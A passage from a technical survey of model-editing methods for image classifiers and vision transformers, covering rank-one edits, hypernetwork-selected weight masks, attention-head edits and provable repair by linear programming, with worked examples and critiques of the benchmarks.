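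This version stores one new pair. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the same least-squares approach to large batches of pairs in language models and spreads the change over several layers.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two features and W is the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged. The memory has four old keys (1, 0) and one old key (0, 1), so the first feature is common and the second is rare. C therefore has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit should change the output for k* = (1, 1) from (1, 1) to v* = (1, 2).

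- The direction C⁻¹k* divides each entry of k* by the matching diagonal entry of C, which gives (0.25, 1).
- The denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
- The wanted change v* − Wk* is (0, 1), so Λ is (0, 0.8).
- The product Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8).

The edited matrix is therefore W′ = [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]], and W′k* = (1, 0.2 + 1.8) = (1, 2), as intended. The last column of the table shows the result of replacing C with the identity matrix.

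| Key | Output before | Output after the edit | Output after an edit that ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 0.5) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 1.8) | (0, 1.5) |

The output for the common key moves by 0.2 and the output for the rare key by 0.8, although both keys overlap equally with k*. Over all five old keys, the squared changes add up to 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. If the method ignored C, both outputs would move by the same amount, and the total would rise to 1.25. The method keeps the total lower by changing the outputs for rare keys more than those for common ones.

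Some later work leaves C out. *SALVE* (2025) applies this simpler formula to the last layer of a ResNet-18, as a baseline for its own method, to stop the network from predicting a class. The key is the feature vector of a typical picture of that class. The new value keeps the old class scores, except that the unwanted class gets a large negative score such as −10. Since only one score changes, the update mainly changes one row of the matrix.

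### Less protection for unusual pictures

The example suggests a weakness under distribution shift. C protects a feature according to how often and how strongly it occurs in the pictures used to compute C, which for Santurkar and colleagues were the ordinary photographs of the test set. Features that respond to bare pencil lines on white paper are probably rare in photographs, so they may get little protection, and an edit could disturb sketches more than photographs. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result.

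The damage also depends on the edited key. If the key for snow has nothing in common with the features of a sketch, s is close to zero and the edit barely affects the sketch, however rare its features are. But snow and blank paper are both white and nearly without texture, so some overlap is plausible. Even then, the disturbance might not change the output of the later layers. A user who expects sketches could protect them better by including some when computing C, although the change would then have to fall on other features.

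In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue that an edit degrades the model when no combination of the old keys can reproduce part of the new key, as may happen when the edit adapts a network to a new kind of image. C contains no information about that part, so, they argue, the update cannot fully separate the new key from the old ones. However, a layer with a few hundred features receives millions of keys from 50,000 photographs, and these probably cover every direction at least weakly. Poorly covered directions are therefore likely to be a more common problem in such a layer than missing ones.

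The number s also affects whether the correction still works under distribution shift. Blurring an image of a snowy road changes the key that reaches the edited layer. If the blurred key has s = 0.6, the layer adds only 60% of the correction, which may not be enough to change the predicted class. An edit in a late layer therefore depends on the earlier, unedited layers producing similar keys for sharp and blurred snow.

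### Convolutions and non-linear layers

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of the picture, so one change to them affects snow wherever it appears. Bau and colleagues define the key as the features at a single position. In one of their examples, a layer with 3 × 3 filters takes 512 features per position and produces 256. Each input position contributes to a 3 × 3 patch of the output, and the value is this whole patch, which contains 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 numbers. The layer's weights form an ordinary matrix of 2,304 rows and 512 columns, so the derivation applies as before. The matrix has about 1.18 million weights, but a rank-one edit is determined by only 2,304 numbers once its direction is fixed.

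This description assumes that neighbouring positions do not depend much on each other. Bau and colleagues tested this by having generators draw small patches of features in isolation and comparing them with patches from complete pictures. In StyleGANv2, the generator they used most, layers 6 to 11 did well enough on this test to be suitable for editing. The assumption less clearly holds for the late layers of a classifier, where the features at each position combine information from a large part of the picture.

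Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In the networks that Santurkar and colleagues edited, a convolution is followed by batch normalization, which rescales each feature, and by a step that sets negative numbers to zero. The exact formula for Λ no longer holds, but the direction C⁻¹k* can stay. The algorithm searches by gradient descent for the Λ that brings the output of the full layer f closest to the target:

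minimise ‖v* − f(k*; W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ)‖ over Λ.

Another way to solve the same problem is to let gradient descent change the whole matrix and periodically remove any part of the change outside the allowed direction. Bau and colleagues did this every ten steps. An edit that covers many positions has many keys, each with its own direction. The algorithm can keep several of these directions, which gives a higher-rank edit, or reduce them to the most informative one.

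Experiments on generators show how much the restriction matters. Bau and colleagues turned church domes into spires in 10,000 generated pictures and made faces smile in another 10,000. They scored how visibly the rest of each picture changed when it shouldn't have, with 0 meaning no difference.

| What the edit could change | Dome pixels changed | Unwanted change, churches | Smiling faces | Unwanted change, faces |
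|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited) | – | – | 78.4% | – |
| One layer, restricted directions | 92.0% | 0.02 | 84.4% | 0.04 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 90.9% | 0.30 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 85.8% | 0.40 |

Without the restriction, the single-layer edit produced more smiles but did several times as much damage elsewhere. For the domes, the restricted edit was better on both counts. Bau and colleagues also used a rank-one edit to remove the imitation watermarks that the church generator had learned from its training pictures. In 1,000 pictures, the original network produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. The edited network produced none, while switching off the 30 features most closely linked to the text left six watermarks.

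### From a pair of pictures to an edited classifier

To edit a generator, a user can paste a hat onto a horse and ask for more pictures like that. A classifier produces only class scores, so Santurkar and colleagues instead get the keys and values from a pair of pictures, which they call an exemplar. One exemplar is a picture of a police van before and after they pasted snow over the road. The network processes both pictures, and the algorithm reads the key from the snowy one, just before the chosen layer, and the value from the original, just after that layer. The edit then changes the layer so that the key for snow retrieves the value for road.

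The procedure never uses the label "police van". This helps the edit generalize, because it does not link snow to one class, but it also means the edit does not directly optimize for a correct prediction. If the layer's output for snow moves only part of the way towards its output for road, the predicted class may stay wrong.

A mask marks the part of the picture that shows the concept. Because the features in a late layer form a coarser grid than the pixels, the algorithm shrinks the mask to the size of that grid. In a layer with a 14 by 14 grid, for example, each cell stands for 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. The edit minimises the total mismatch over the marked cells, and its direction comes from the single vector that best represents all their keys. With several exemplars, the edit uses the marked cells from all the pictures together.

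Surprisingly, the edits corrected more errors when Santurkar and colleagues dropped the mask and matched the two pictures over their entire area. They suggest that this restrains the edit, because the van and the sky look the same in both pictures and the keys for those areas have to keep their old values. They used the unmasked version for both of their tests on real photographs.

In a ResNet, the shortcut around a block can weaken or cancel an edit made in the middle of the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited only the last convolution in a block and counted the shortcut's contribution as part of that layer's output. They focused on later layers because both editing and fine-tuning had worked less well on earlier layers in preliminary trials. For the tests on real photographs, they edited the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and a late layer of CLIP. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues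 argue, however, that no single layer is the best one to edit for every fault.

### Vehicles on snow

To test the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues chose seven ImageNet classes that often appear with roads: racing car, army tank, fire truck, car wheel, traffic light, school bus and motor scooter. They searched Flickr for each class name plus "on snow" and selected by hand the pictures that clearly showed both the object and a snowy road. This gave about 20 photographs per class, but only nine of traffic lights. Police vans are not among the seven classes, so any improvement had to carry over from one class to others and from pasted texture to real snow.

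The edit improved VGG16's accuracy on several classes. The network had labelled a motor scooter as a snowmobile, and a traffic light and a car wheel as snowplows, but it classified all three correctly after the edit. Local and global fine-tuning on the same pair of pictures did not improve accuracy. The paper shows the results for each class in a bar chart without exact values, and each class has 20 pictures, so one picture changes its accuracy by five percentage points. The pattern across classes is therefore better evidence than the result for any one class. The researchers took the settings from their larger study with artificial pictures rather than tuning them on these photographs, which makes the result more credible.

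An edit that makes snow look like road might harm classes that depend on snow, such as "ski". To check, Santurkar and colleagues used a segmentation model, a network that outlines the objects in a picture, to find the 246 pictures with snow among ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three pictures. With so few pictures, the true loss could be anything from zero to about three points, and the average could also hide a larger loss in one class. The snow pictures were a sensible place to look for damage because, among ordinary photographs, their keys are the most similar to the edited one. But they are all sharp colour photographs, so the result doesn't show how the edit affects accuracy on sketches or blurred pictures. Brown and colleagues later ran corruption tests on networks edited with this method and with a variant that searches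 for a low-rank change directly.

### The word "iPod"

The second test on real photographs concerned a spurious cue in CLIP, which may classify a household object as an iPod if someone attaches a piece of paper with the handwritten word "iPod" to it. Santurkar and colleagues photographed a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle against a plain background. They photographed each object on its own, with the word attached, and with a blank piece of paper attached. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP classified all six objects as iPods when the word was there but classified them correctly with the blank paper, so the writing caused the error, not the paper covering part of the object.

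The edit mapped the key for the word to the value for a blank area. The researchers tried two exemplars, a real photograph of the teapot with the handwritten note and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the typed word pasted on. They made the original for each by covering the word with white. Both edits corrected all six errors, so even typed text on an unrelated object was enough to fix the response to handwriting.

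With one exemplar, local fine-tuning corrected only three of the six photographs, and the model still classified the mug, the toilet paper and the vase as iPods. Global fine-tuning corrected five, but the model then classified the vase as a teapot, the class of the training example. Global fine-tuning also clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods, whereas the edit had no substantial effect on it. The test is very small, and because all six photographs carried the same word, it doesn't test how the edited model would respond to a different word on the paper.

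### Concepts in new styles

Collecting real photographs for hundreds of such tests would take too long, so Santurkar and colleagues built artificial tests from existing photographs. Two segmentation models found concepts such as "road", "wheel" and "grass" in the photographs. One recognised 182 concepts and the other 1,230. A style-transfer network then redrew only the concept in a new style, such as a wheel in wood or a road in gravel. The editing study used eight styles: black and white, floral, autumn colours, furry, graffiti, gravel, snow and wood.

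The researchers kept only the combinations where an edit could make a visible difference. A concept had to affect at least three classes and appear in at least 20% of the test pictures of each, and changing its style had to reduce the network's accuracy on those pictures by at least 15%. They also manually removed cases where the concept was essential to the class. For example, an edit should not be expected to help a network distinguish a terrier from a poodle when the dog's appearance has been replaced with a wooden texture, because hardly anything is left to tell them apart.

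For each remaining combination, the edit used three or ten exemplars from a single class, all with the same style picture. The tests covered the same class and other classes, each with the same style picture and with a different one, such as another kind of wood. The score was the percentage of errors corrected, counting only pictures the network had classified correctly before the change of style. The study included two networks trained on ImageNet and two trained on Places-365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories.

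| Network | Training data | Ordinary accuracy before editing |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 73.70% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.77% |
| VGG16 | Places-365 | 54.02% |
| ResNet-18 | Places-365 | 54.24% |

Editing and fine-tuning both corrected many errors in the class that supplied the exemplars, even with new style pictures. In the other classes, editing with three exemplars often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it fixed. The pattern was the same for all four networks and with ten exemplars. Giving fine-tuning more exemplars, or allowing a larger drop in ordinary accuracy, often made its results on the other classes worse.

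The likely reason is that the fine-tuning used labels. When every training picture with a wooden wheel is labeled "car", the easiest way to reduce the error is to predict "car" whenever a wooden wheel appears, which causes new mistakes on trucks and scooters. The same shortcut would explain why the vase became a teapot. But the edit differs from this fine-tuning in two ways, since it matches features instead of labels and also restricts the direction of the change, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The results on generators suggest that the restriction helps on its own, because unrestricted single-layer edits there had the same feature-matching goal and did more damage. For classifiers, it is fairer to compare the edit with fine-tuning that uses the feature-matching goal of Brown and colleagues.

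The researchers also limited how much accuracy each method could lose. For each combination, they tried a range of layers, step sizes and numbers of steps, and allowed only settings that lowered ordinary test accuracy by no more than 0.25%. If that figure means percentage points, the limit is 125 fewer correctly classified pictures among ImageNet's 50,000. When every setting exceeded the limit, they made no edit. They report that the exact limit made little difference to the results. Because the study required the loss of accuracy to be small, that small loss is not evidence that edits are usually harmless. A user who picks a layer and a step size without checking accuracy could lose much more.

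The limit is also weak evidence about unusual images. Santurkar and colleagues computed C from the same test photographs they used to measure the loss in accuracy. C is computed from millions of keys, so it is unlikely to be fitted closely to individual pictures, but they measured the loss only on the kind of image that C protects best.

### What the user has to supply

Each edit or fine-tuning run in the classifier study took a little over a minute on a cluster made up mainly of consumer graphics cards from 2017. Preparation is harder, because the user needs to know which concept causes the errors, where it is in at least one picture, and what should replace it.

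Changing one concept at a time can help to find the cause of a classifier's errors. When Santurkar and colleagues altered the grass in test pictures, VGG16 lost 25% accuracy on croquet balls but none on collies, so the network relies on grass to recognise croquet balls but not collies. They also found that it relies on roads to recognise racing cars and on dresses to recognise grooms. This search works only for concepts that a segmentation model can outline, so it can't find faults that come from the camera or from a subtle combination of features.

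The replacement has to line up with the original because the edit compares the two pictures cell by cell. This is easy for snow on a road. It is harder for a pencil sketch, which differs from a photograph across the whole picture rather than in a single patch. An edit for sketches would need a photograph and a drawing of the same object with the same outline, and the key would have to represent an entire style.

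The user must also decide whether the two concepts should count as the same. Santurkar and colleagues warn against the snow edit if people can recognise some of the classifier's classes only by the snow. They add that an attacker could use the method to change a model's behaviour towards one group of people.

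## How are vision transformers edited?

The snow edit requires information about the faulty concept, and Yang and colleagues object that people often lack it. Their 2024 method, one of the first for editing vision transformers, needs only a misclassified picture and its correct label. A second network picks the weights to change, and ordinary fine-tuning then changes them.

### Why language-model methods do not transfer directly

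Most methods for editing transformers were developed to correct facts in language models. Vision transformers have the same kinds of layers, so these methods can run on them, but some of the methods' assumptions no longer hold.

One assumption concerns where to edit. *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces language-model editing techniques to the finding that the middle-layer vector for the last token of a sentence's subject strongly influences which fact the model gives. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. In a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, an editor can concentrate on the vector for "Tower". A picture has no last word, and an object such as a volleyball may cover dozens of patches, with neighbouring patches carrying much the same information. The paper's own editor is for models that answer questions about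 pictures. It changes the intermediate features of the image regions that matter for the question, but a classifier receives no question that could point to a region.

The direction of attention also differs. In GPT-style language models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first place where the whole name is available. In a vision transformer, all patches exchange information from the first block on, and the middle of the network has no comparable place where information comes together.

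Even for language models, researchers dispute whether it is useful to search for where a fact is stored. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that where a fact seems to be stored is not a reliable guide to where an edit will work, and that a fact may be spread over much of the network. They therefore look for weights that produce a successful edit when changed, whether or not those weights "contain" the error.

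### Narrowing the search to three layers

ViT-B/16, the network in the main experiments, has too many weights to search one by one, so Yang and colleagues first tried fine-tuning its layers in groups of three (blocks 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and so on up to 10 to 12), starting with the feed-forward layers and then the attention layers. They tested this on 100 photographs of volleyballs that the network had labelled as basketballs. Fine-tuning the attention layers did too much damage to unrelated predictions. The feed-forward layers of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalization and locality, and all later experiments with the method use them.

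The architecture may explain why these layers did better than the last three. The head uses only the class token, so a change to the feed-forward layer of block 12 can affect the prediction only through that vector. A change in blocks 8 to 10 also alters the patch vectors, which later attention stages still pass on to the class token. However, Yang and colleagues chose the layers solely from results on a single confusion, which is also one of the groups in their benchmark.

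Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers in a feed-forward layer has 768 incoming weights in one matrix and 768 outgoing weights in another. The method selects or leaves out each set of 768 weights as a whole. For six matrices, this means 3,072 × 6 = 18,432 choices, covering about 14.2 million weights, or 16.5% of the network.

### Training a network to choose the weights

A hypernetwork selects the weights to change. It receives the features the classifier has computed for a picture and returns a mask, a list of 18,432 entries that mark which sets of weights to change. Training it requires many example failures, and real ones are hard to collect, so Yang and colleagues make artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture onto another. The pictures are 224 by 224 pixels, and the patches range from 48 by 48 to 128 by 128, or 5% to 33% of the picture's area. The patch tends to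 shift the classifier's probabilities, and the training task is to undo this shift. The classifier doesn't have to mislabel the patched picture, because the target is its own set of probabilities for the clean picture.

Training consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, five steps of gradient descent change the classifier so that its probabilities for the doctored picture x move towards those for the clean picture x′. The mask m limits the change:

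φ′ = φ + m ⊙ Δφ,

where φ stands for the original weights, Δφ for the change that gradient descent proposes, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is zero, the weight stays as it was. The outer loop then judges the mask by the result and improves the hypernetwork so as to minimise

KL(p(x′; φ) ‖ p(x; φ′)) + λ‖m‖₁.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the edited classifier gives the doctored picture the same probabilities that the original classifier gave the clean one. The second term is the sum of the mask's entries, so it adds a penalty for every selected set of weights, and λ determines the size of that penalty. Results hardly changed when Yang and colleagues varied λ between 0.2 and 5.

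The penalty on selected weights is the only part of the training that favours locality. The hypernetwork gets no training signal about how its edits affect unrelated images. The penalty relies on the assumption that editing fewer weights disturbs fewer predictions, which is plausible but gives much less specific protection than the matrix C does in a rank-one edit.

Gradient descent can't train the hypernetwork through a mask of only zeros and ones, because a tiny adjustment to the hypernetwork usually leaves the mask unchanged. During training, the mask therefore passes through a steep sigmoid function, which produces values close to zero or one but still changes smoothly. Tracing the effect of the hypernetwork through all five inner steps would also take a lot of memory and time. Yang and colleagues avoid this by first searching for a good mask for each doctored picture directly, in ten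 steps, and then training the hypernetwork to predict that mask. The whole training process takes about nine hours on one graphics card.

They also tried another kind of artificial failure, in which an algorithm makes barely visible changes to a picture that cause the classifier to misclassify it. Hypernetworks trained on either kind performed about equally well, even on oil paintings, which resemble neither. They say it is an open question why training on artificial failures works for real ones.

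### Editing with one picture

To correct a real error, the user gives the method one misclassified picture and its correct label. The hypernetwork computes the mask from the picture alone, and a cut-off turns the mask into zeros and ones. Gradient descent then fine-tunes the selected weights for at most 100 steps, stopping early if the loss for the correct label falls below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. Fine-tuning therefore continues well after the label becomes correct, which makes the edit reliable but probably also less local.

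The cut-off controls how much of the network changes. Yang and colleagues tested five levels, from 12.4% of all weights (about 10.6 million) down to 0.83% (about 700,000). Even the smallest edit is determined by far more numbers than a rank-one edit, which depends on only a few thousand. As the share of edited weights fell, locality improved and generalization declined, and two rival methods for selecting weights showed the same pattern. A user who cares most about leaving other predictions alone can choose a high cut-off, but the correction will then carry over to fewer similar pictures.

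### A benchmark of the network's own failures

Yang and colleagues tested the method on pictures that the unedited network gets wrong. To find them, they collected unlabelled photographs from Flickr using search terms for ImageNet's classes. They then ran the ViT-B/16 they wanted to edit and a second network with the same architecture, which had started from CLIP's weights and generally did better on unfamiliar pictures. They kept the photographs for which the two predictions were furthest apart in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. They used the stronger network's predictions as proposed labels, which two of the researchers checked.

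| Part of the benchmark | Pictures | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 2,354 | 16 groups, each with one correct class and one wrong answer, such as volleyball labelled as basketball |
| Oil paintings | 860 | 22 classes, such as bullfrog, shovel and wine bottle, made with an image generator |
| Stage light | 1,092 | 32 classes, such as laptop, vase and motor scooter, generated with unusual lighting |
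| Borderline pictures, for locality | 2,071 | Pictures from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch that the network only just gets right |

The natural groups range from 49 pictures (umbrellas labelled as restaurants) to 410 (jeeps labelled as half-tracks, a type of military vehicle). In some groups the "wrong" label is arguably also right. For example, the network labels bananas as a grocery store and cheeseburgers as a plate, and a photograph can easily show both. An edit that replaces "grocery store" with "banana" may change which of two visible things the network names, rather than repair its perception.

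The generalization rate also means different things in different parts of the benchmark. All pictures in a natural group have the same correct label, so the rate can't show whether an edited network predicts "volleyball" too often. The benchmark has no separate test on photographs of real basketballs to check for this.

For the oil paintings, the formula counts every other painting in the group as a neighbour, including those of other classes. The learned mask reaches a rate of 60% or more on this group, which would be surprisingly high under that definition because only about one painting in twenty shows the same kind of object as the one used for the edit. Yang and colleagues may have compared paintings only within a class, or the unedited network may already have recognised many of them. Without a breakdown by class, the rate is weak evidence that an edit using a painting of a frog helps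 the network recognise a painting of a syringe.

The experiments always test an edit on pictures from the same group as the picture used to make it. They therefore show whether a correction carries over to more pictures under the same shift, but not whether it carries over to a new shift, such as from a photograph of a volleyball to a volleyball in oil paint or under stage light.

### What the locality rate measures

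Yang and colleagues describe the locality rate as measuring whether the edited network keeps its earlier predictions, but their formula compares the new predictions with the true labels. They took their three scores from *Transformer-Patcher* (2023), a language-model study that defines locality as staying accurate on irrelevant examples. The two definitions give the same number for ViT-B/16 because every borderline picture had to be one that the unedited network classified correctly, so its earlier predictions match the true labels.

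With this choice, the rate counts only correct answers that become wrong. It doesn't change if an edit corrects an error on an unrelated picture or replaces one wrong answer with another. The definitions are also not guaranteed to agree for ViT-S/16, the smaller network in the study, because the borderline pictures were selected using ViT-B/16's probabilities.

Yang and colleagues looked for borderline pictures because most ImageNet photographs are easy to classify, and an edit rarely changes the predicted label of an easy picture. In each selected picture, the probability of the correct class exceeds that of the runner-up by less than 0.05. If the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.41, for instance, shifting the difference between the two class scores by 0.1 is enough to change the predicted label.

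The rate therefore exaggerates the average damage by design. Suppose an edit has a locality rate of 85%, so that it spoils 15% of the 2,071 borderline pictures, or about 310. The three source collections contain 130,000 pictures. If no pictures outside the borderline set changed, the loss would be only about 0.24% of the total. Pictures further from the border may change too, so the true loss could be higher, but 15% would greatly overstate the loss of ordinary accuracy. The borderline set works better as a sensitive test for comparing editing methods.

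The set includes drawings and renditions, which makes it one of the few locality tests for edited transformers that go beyond ordinary photographs. But Yang and colleagues report only one combined rate for all three sources, so their results can't show whether editing harms a vision transformer more on unusual pictures than on ordinary ones.

### How the methods compare

Yang and colleagues compared the learned mask with several methods, mostly from work on language models. The table lists the main ones. KE and MEND also use a hypernetwork, but theirs produces the weight changes directly instead of a mask. ROME solves the same kind of least-squares problem as the snow edit. T-Patcher comes from *Transformer-Patcher*.

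| Method | What it changes in the vision transformer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All weights in feed-forward layers 8 to 10 | Worse balance than the learned mask |
| ROME | The second matrix of the last feed-forward layer | Weak generalization |
| MEND and KE | The last three feed-forward layers | Low locality after edits on natural photographs, weak generalization on generated pictures |
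| T-Patcher | Adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer | Generalization varies widely with the picture used for the edit |
| LoRA | Adds low-rank matrices to every attention layer | Good locality, weak generalization |
| Learned mask | Selected weights in feed-forward layers 8 to 10 | Best balance of the two rates |

Nearly all the methods corrected the picture used for the edit almost 100% of the time, so they differ mainly in how they balance generalization and locality. At a given level of locality, the learned mask generalized better than the alternatives, and the results for ViT-S/16 were similar. The learned mask also didn't use the old training data that ROME and T-Patcher use to protect unrelated predictions.

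The study, including its appendix, shows these rates only as curves. Rough ranges can be read from the plots for the learned mask on ViT-B/16, and each range covers several cut-offs and both kinds of artificial failure.

| Pictures used for the edit | Generalization rate | Locality rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 78% to 95% | about 80% to 90% |
| Oil paintings | about 60% to 78% | about 74% to 84% |
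| Stage light | about 70% to 95% | about 65% to 80% |

All three rows use the same locality pictures, so edits on generated pictures did more damage than edits on natural photographs. In the worst case, a single stage-light edit damaged the predictions for about a third of the borderline pictures. Edits on generated pictures may do more damage because the network starts further from the correct answer, so fine-tuning has to change the weights more before it reaches 99%. If so, correcting the pictures that most need an edit also does the most damage to other predictions.

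The comparison could have been more favourable to the language-model methods. Yang and colleagues searched for the best layers for fine-tuning and used them for the learned mask, but applied ROME, MEND, KE and T-Patcher to the last one or three layers. In language models, ROME edits the middle layers, so its weak result here may be partly due to the choice of layers. The hypernetworks for MEND and KE also learned to change predictions to classes chosen at random from the network's top answers, while the mask's hypernetwork trained on images with simulated shifts. The fairest comparison is with plain fine-tuning, which works on the same layers and differs only in having no mask. The learned mask gives a better balance than plain fine-tuning, but a mask could help simply because it leaves most of the weights unchanged.

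### Random masks

Yang and colleagues separated these two explanations by replacing the learned masks with random ones that selected equally many weights. On natural photographs, random masks did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes small weight changes to zero. They became clearly worse than the learned masks once the edit covered less than 1.65% of the network. Of the five levels tested in the main comparison, only the smallest, 0.83%, is below that threshold. Choosing the right weights therefore matters most for very sparse edits, while a good part of the benefit of larger edits comes from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

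The researchers give no error bars because, they say, fine-tuning on a given picture always produces the same result. That is true for plain fine-tuning, but random masks vary between draws and hypernetworks vary between training runs. Small gaps between the curves may therefore be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the masks depend on the picture. The selected weights overlapped substantially for two pictures from the same group and much less for pictures from different groups. They conclude that the hypernetwork finds the weights responsible for each error.

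However, the overlap between unrelated groups is far above chance. Two random masks that each select 5% of the weights would share only about 2.6% of all the weights selected by either mask, whereas the plotted average overlaps start at around 20%. Some weights in blocks 8 to 10 seem to be useful for almost any edit. A single fixed mask of those weights might perform nearly as well as a new mask for each picture and would not need a hypernetwork during the edit, but the study does not test this.

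Given two or three failures from the same group, the method averages their masks before applying the cut-off, which improved the balance between generalization and locality. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra pictures may show more clearly which weights the failures have in common, though fine-tuning on more than one example also makes it harder to fit the peculiarities of a single photograph.

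### Many edits on one network

Yang and colleagues started from the original weights for each edit, so every result above comes from a network with only one correction, made from one to three similar pictures. When a classifier is in use, errors turn up one after another. *Transformer-Patcher* formalises this as sequential editing, in which each correction is made to the previously corrected network and must not undo earlier corrections. The learned mask has not been tested this way, and Yang and colleagues leave editing whole batches of errors to future work.

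The damage from successive edits could add up, overlap or partly cancel out. The masks share weights, so a second edit would often change the same weights as the first, which is a concern. T-Patcher avoids this conflict by adding a new neuron for each mistake. However, the neuron must respond to the right pictures, and T-Patcher's uneven generalization on vision transformers suggests that it often doesn't.

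### Editing through attention heads

A later method edits attention instead of the feed-forward layers. Each attention stage has several heads, which compute separate mixtures of the patch vectors. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, found that attention influences a vision transformer's predictions more strongly than the feed-forward layers do. They criticise earlier editing methods for copying the focus on feed-forward layers from work on language models. Their method identifies the heads most responsible for an error and removes the corresponding features. It also learns a matrix that adjusts the image's features, to balance correcting the error against keeping predictions on unrelated images stable. They report better generalization and locality than existing methods on several datasets and benchmarks.

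This finding can be consistent with the earlier trial, in which fine-tuning attention layers did the most harm to locality. If attention strongly influences predictions, broad changes to three whole attention layers will disturb many of them, while removing a few features from selected heads may not. The better place to edit can therefore depend on the kind of change. One researcher, Long-Kai Huang, worked on both methods, so the newer claim still needs independent confirmation.

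Heads can also be weakened without changing any weights. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a technique for CLIP's image encoder that changes the attention matrix, the numbers that set how much each vector takes from every other. For a chosen head, the technique lowers the numbers for the image patches by an adjustable amount. The head then contributes less information from the picture, while the rest of the attention stage works as before. The technique aims to improve the image representation in general rather than to correct one stated error. Head-level changes like this one can be easy to reverse, since restoring the original attention matrix restores the original model.

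## Can an edit guarantee the corrected predictions?

Gradient descent usually corrects a single misclassified picture but may fail to correct hundreds at once. When it does fail, the user can't tell whether another step size would have worked. In provable repair, the user lists images with their correct labels, and a solver looks for a small weight change that makes the network classify every listed image correctly. An early exact method could repair only three inputs of a small aircraft-control network, even after running for days. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) made much larger repairs possible by turning the task into a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle such programs efficiently.

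### From a correct label to linear inequalities

The easiest layer to repair is the head, which computes the scores z = Wf + b. If only the head changes, the features f of each listed image stay the same, so every score is a sum of unknown weights times known numbers. An image with the correct class y gets the right label if

z_y − z_c ≥ m for every other class c,

where m is a small positive margin that rules out ties. With 1,000 classes, each image adds 999 inequalities. Among all the weight changes that satisfy them, the solver picks the smallest, measured either by the sum of the absolute changes or by the largest single change.

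Suppose a network has only two classes, "bus" and "snowplow", and two features. The bus row of W is (2, 0.5), the snowplow row is (1, 1.5), and b is zero. A bus in snow has the features (1, 2), which give a bus score of 3 and a snowplow score of 4, so the network is wrong. The user requires "bus" to win by 0.5 and allows changes only to the bus row. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes to its two weights, the requirement is

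3 + d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 4.5, or d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 1.5.

The second feature is twice as strong in this picture, so changing its weight has twice the effect on the bus score. The smallest total change is therefore d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0.75, which makes the new bus row (2, 1.25). Minimising the largest single change would instead give 0.5 for both. The table also includes two pictures that the user did not list.

| Picture | Features | Bus score before | Bus score after | Snowplow score | Label after the edit |
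|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus in snow (listed) | (1, 2) | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | bus, correct |
| The same bus, blurred | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | snowplow, still wrong |
| A real snowplow | (1, 3) | 3.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | bus, newly wrong |

The edit is the smallest possible and meets its guarantee, but the correction fails when the bus picture is blurred, and the network now mislabels a real snowplow. A small weight change can have a large effect when it involves features that ordinary pictures use heavily. The rank-one edit guards against this with statistics from old pictures, which this program lacks. The user can protect the snowplow by listing it too. Requiring the snowplow's correct label to win by 0.5 adds the inequality d₁ + 3d₂ ≤ 1.5. The smallest solution is then d₁ = 1.5 and d₂ = 0, which doubles the total change, and the network still mislabels the blurred bus.

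### Repairing earlier layers

Changing an earlier layer is harder because many networks set negative numbers to zero between layers. A unit is "on" for an image if its input is positive and "off" otherwise, and the activation pattern records which units are on. While the pattern stays fixed, the scores respond linearly to changes in one layer's weights:

new scores = z(x) + JΔ.

Here Δ lists the weight changes, and the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each score. If the edit switches a unit on or off, J no longer describes the network. Finding a repair when units may switch freely is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

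Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by running two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy uses that pattern to compute the scores. Editing can't change the pattern, so the inequalities are exact. The solver either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer of this doubled network or proves that no change to that layer will work.

However, the result is no longer an ordinary network. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) keep a single copy of the network and add inequalities that fix each unit as on or off for each listed image. One linear program can change the weights of one layer and the biases (added constants) of that layer and all later ones. Changing the weights of two layers at once would multiply unknowns together, making the program nonlinear. The extra inequalities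 can also rule out valid repairs, so a repair may exist even when the solver finds none.

### Repairs of ImageNet classifiers

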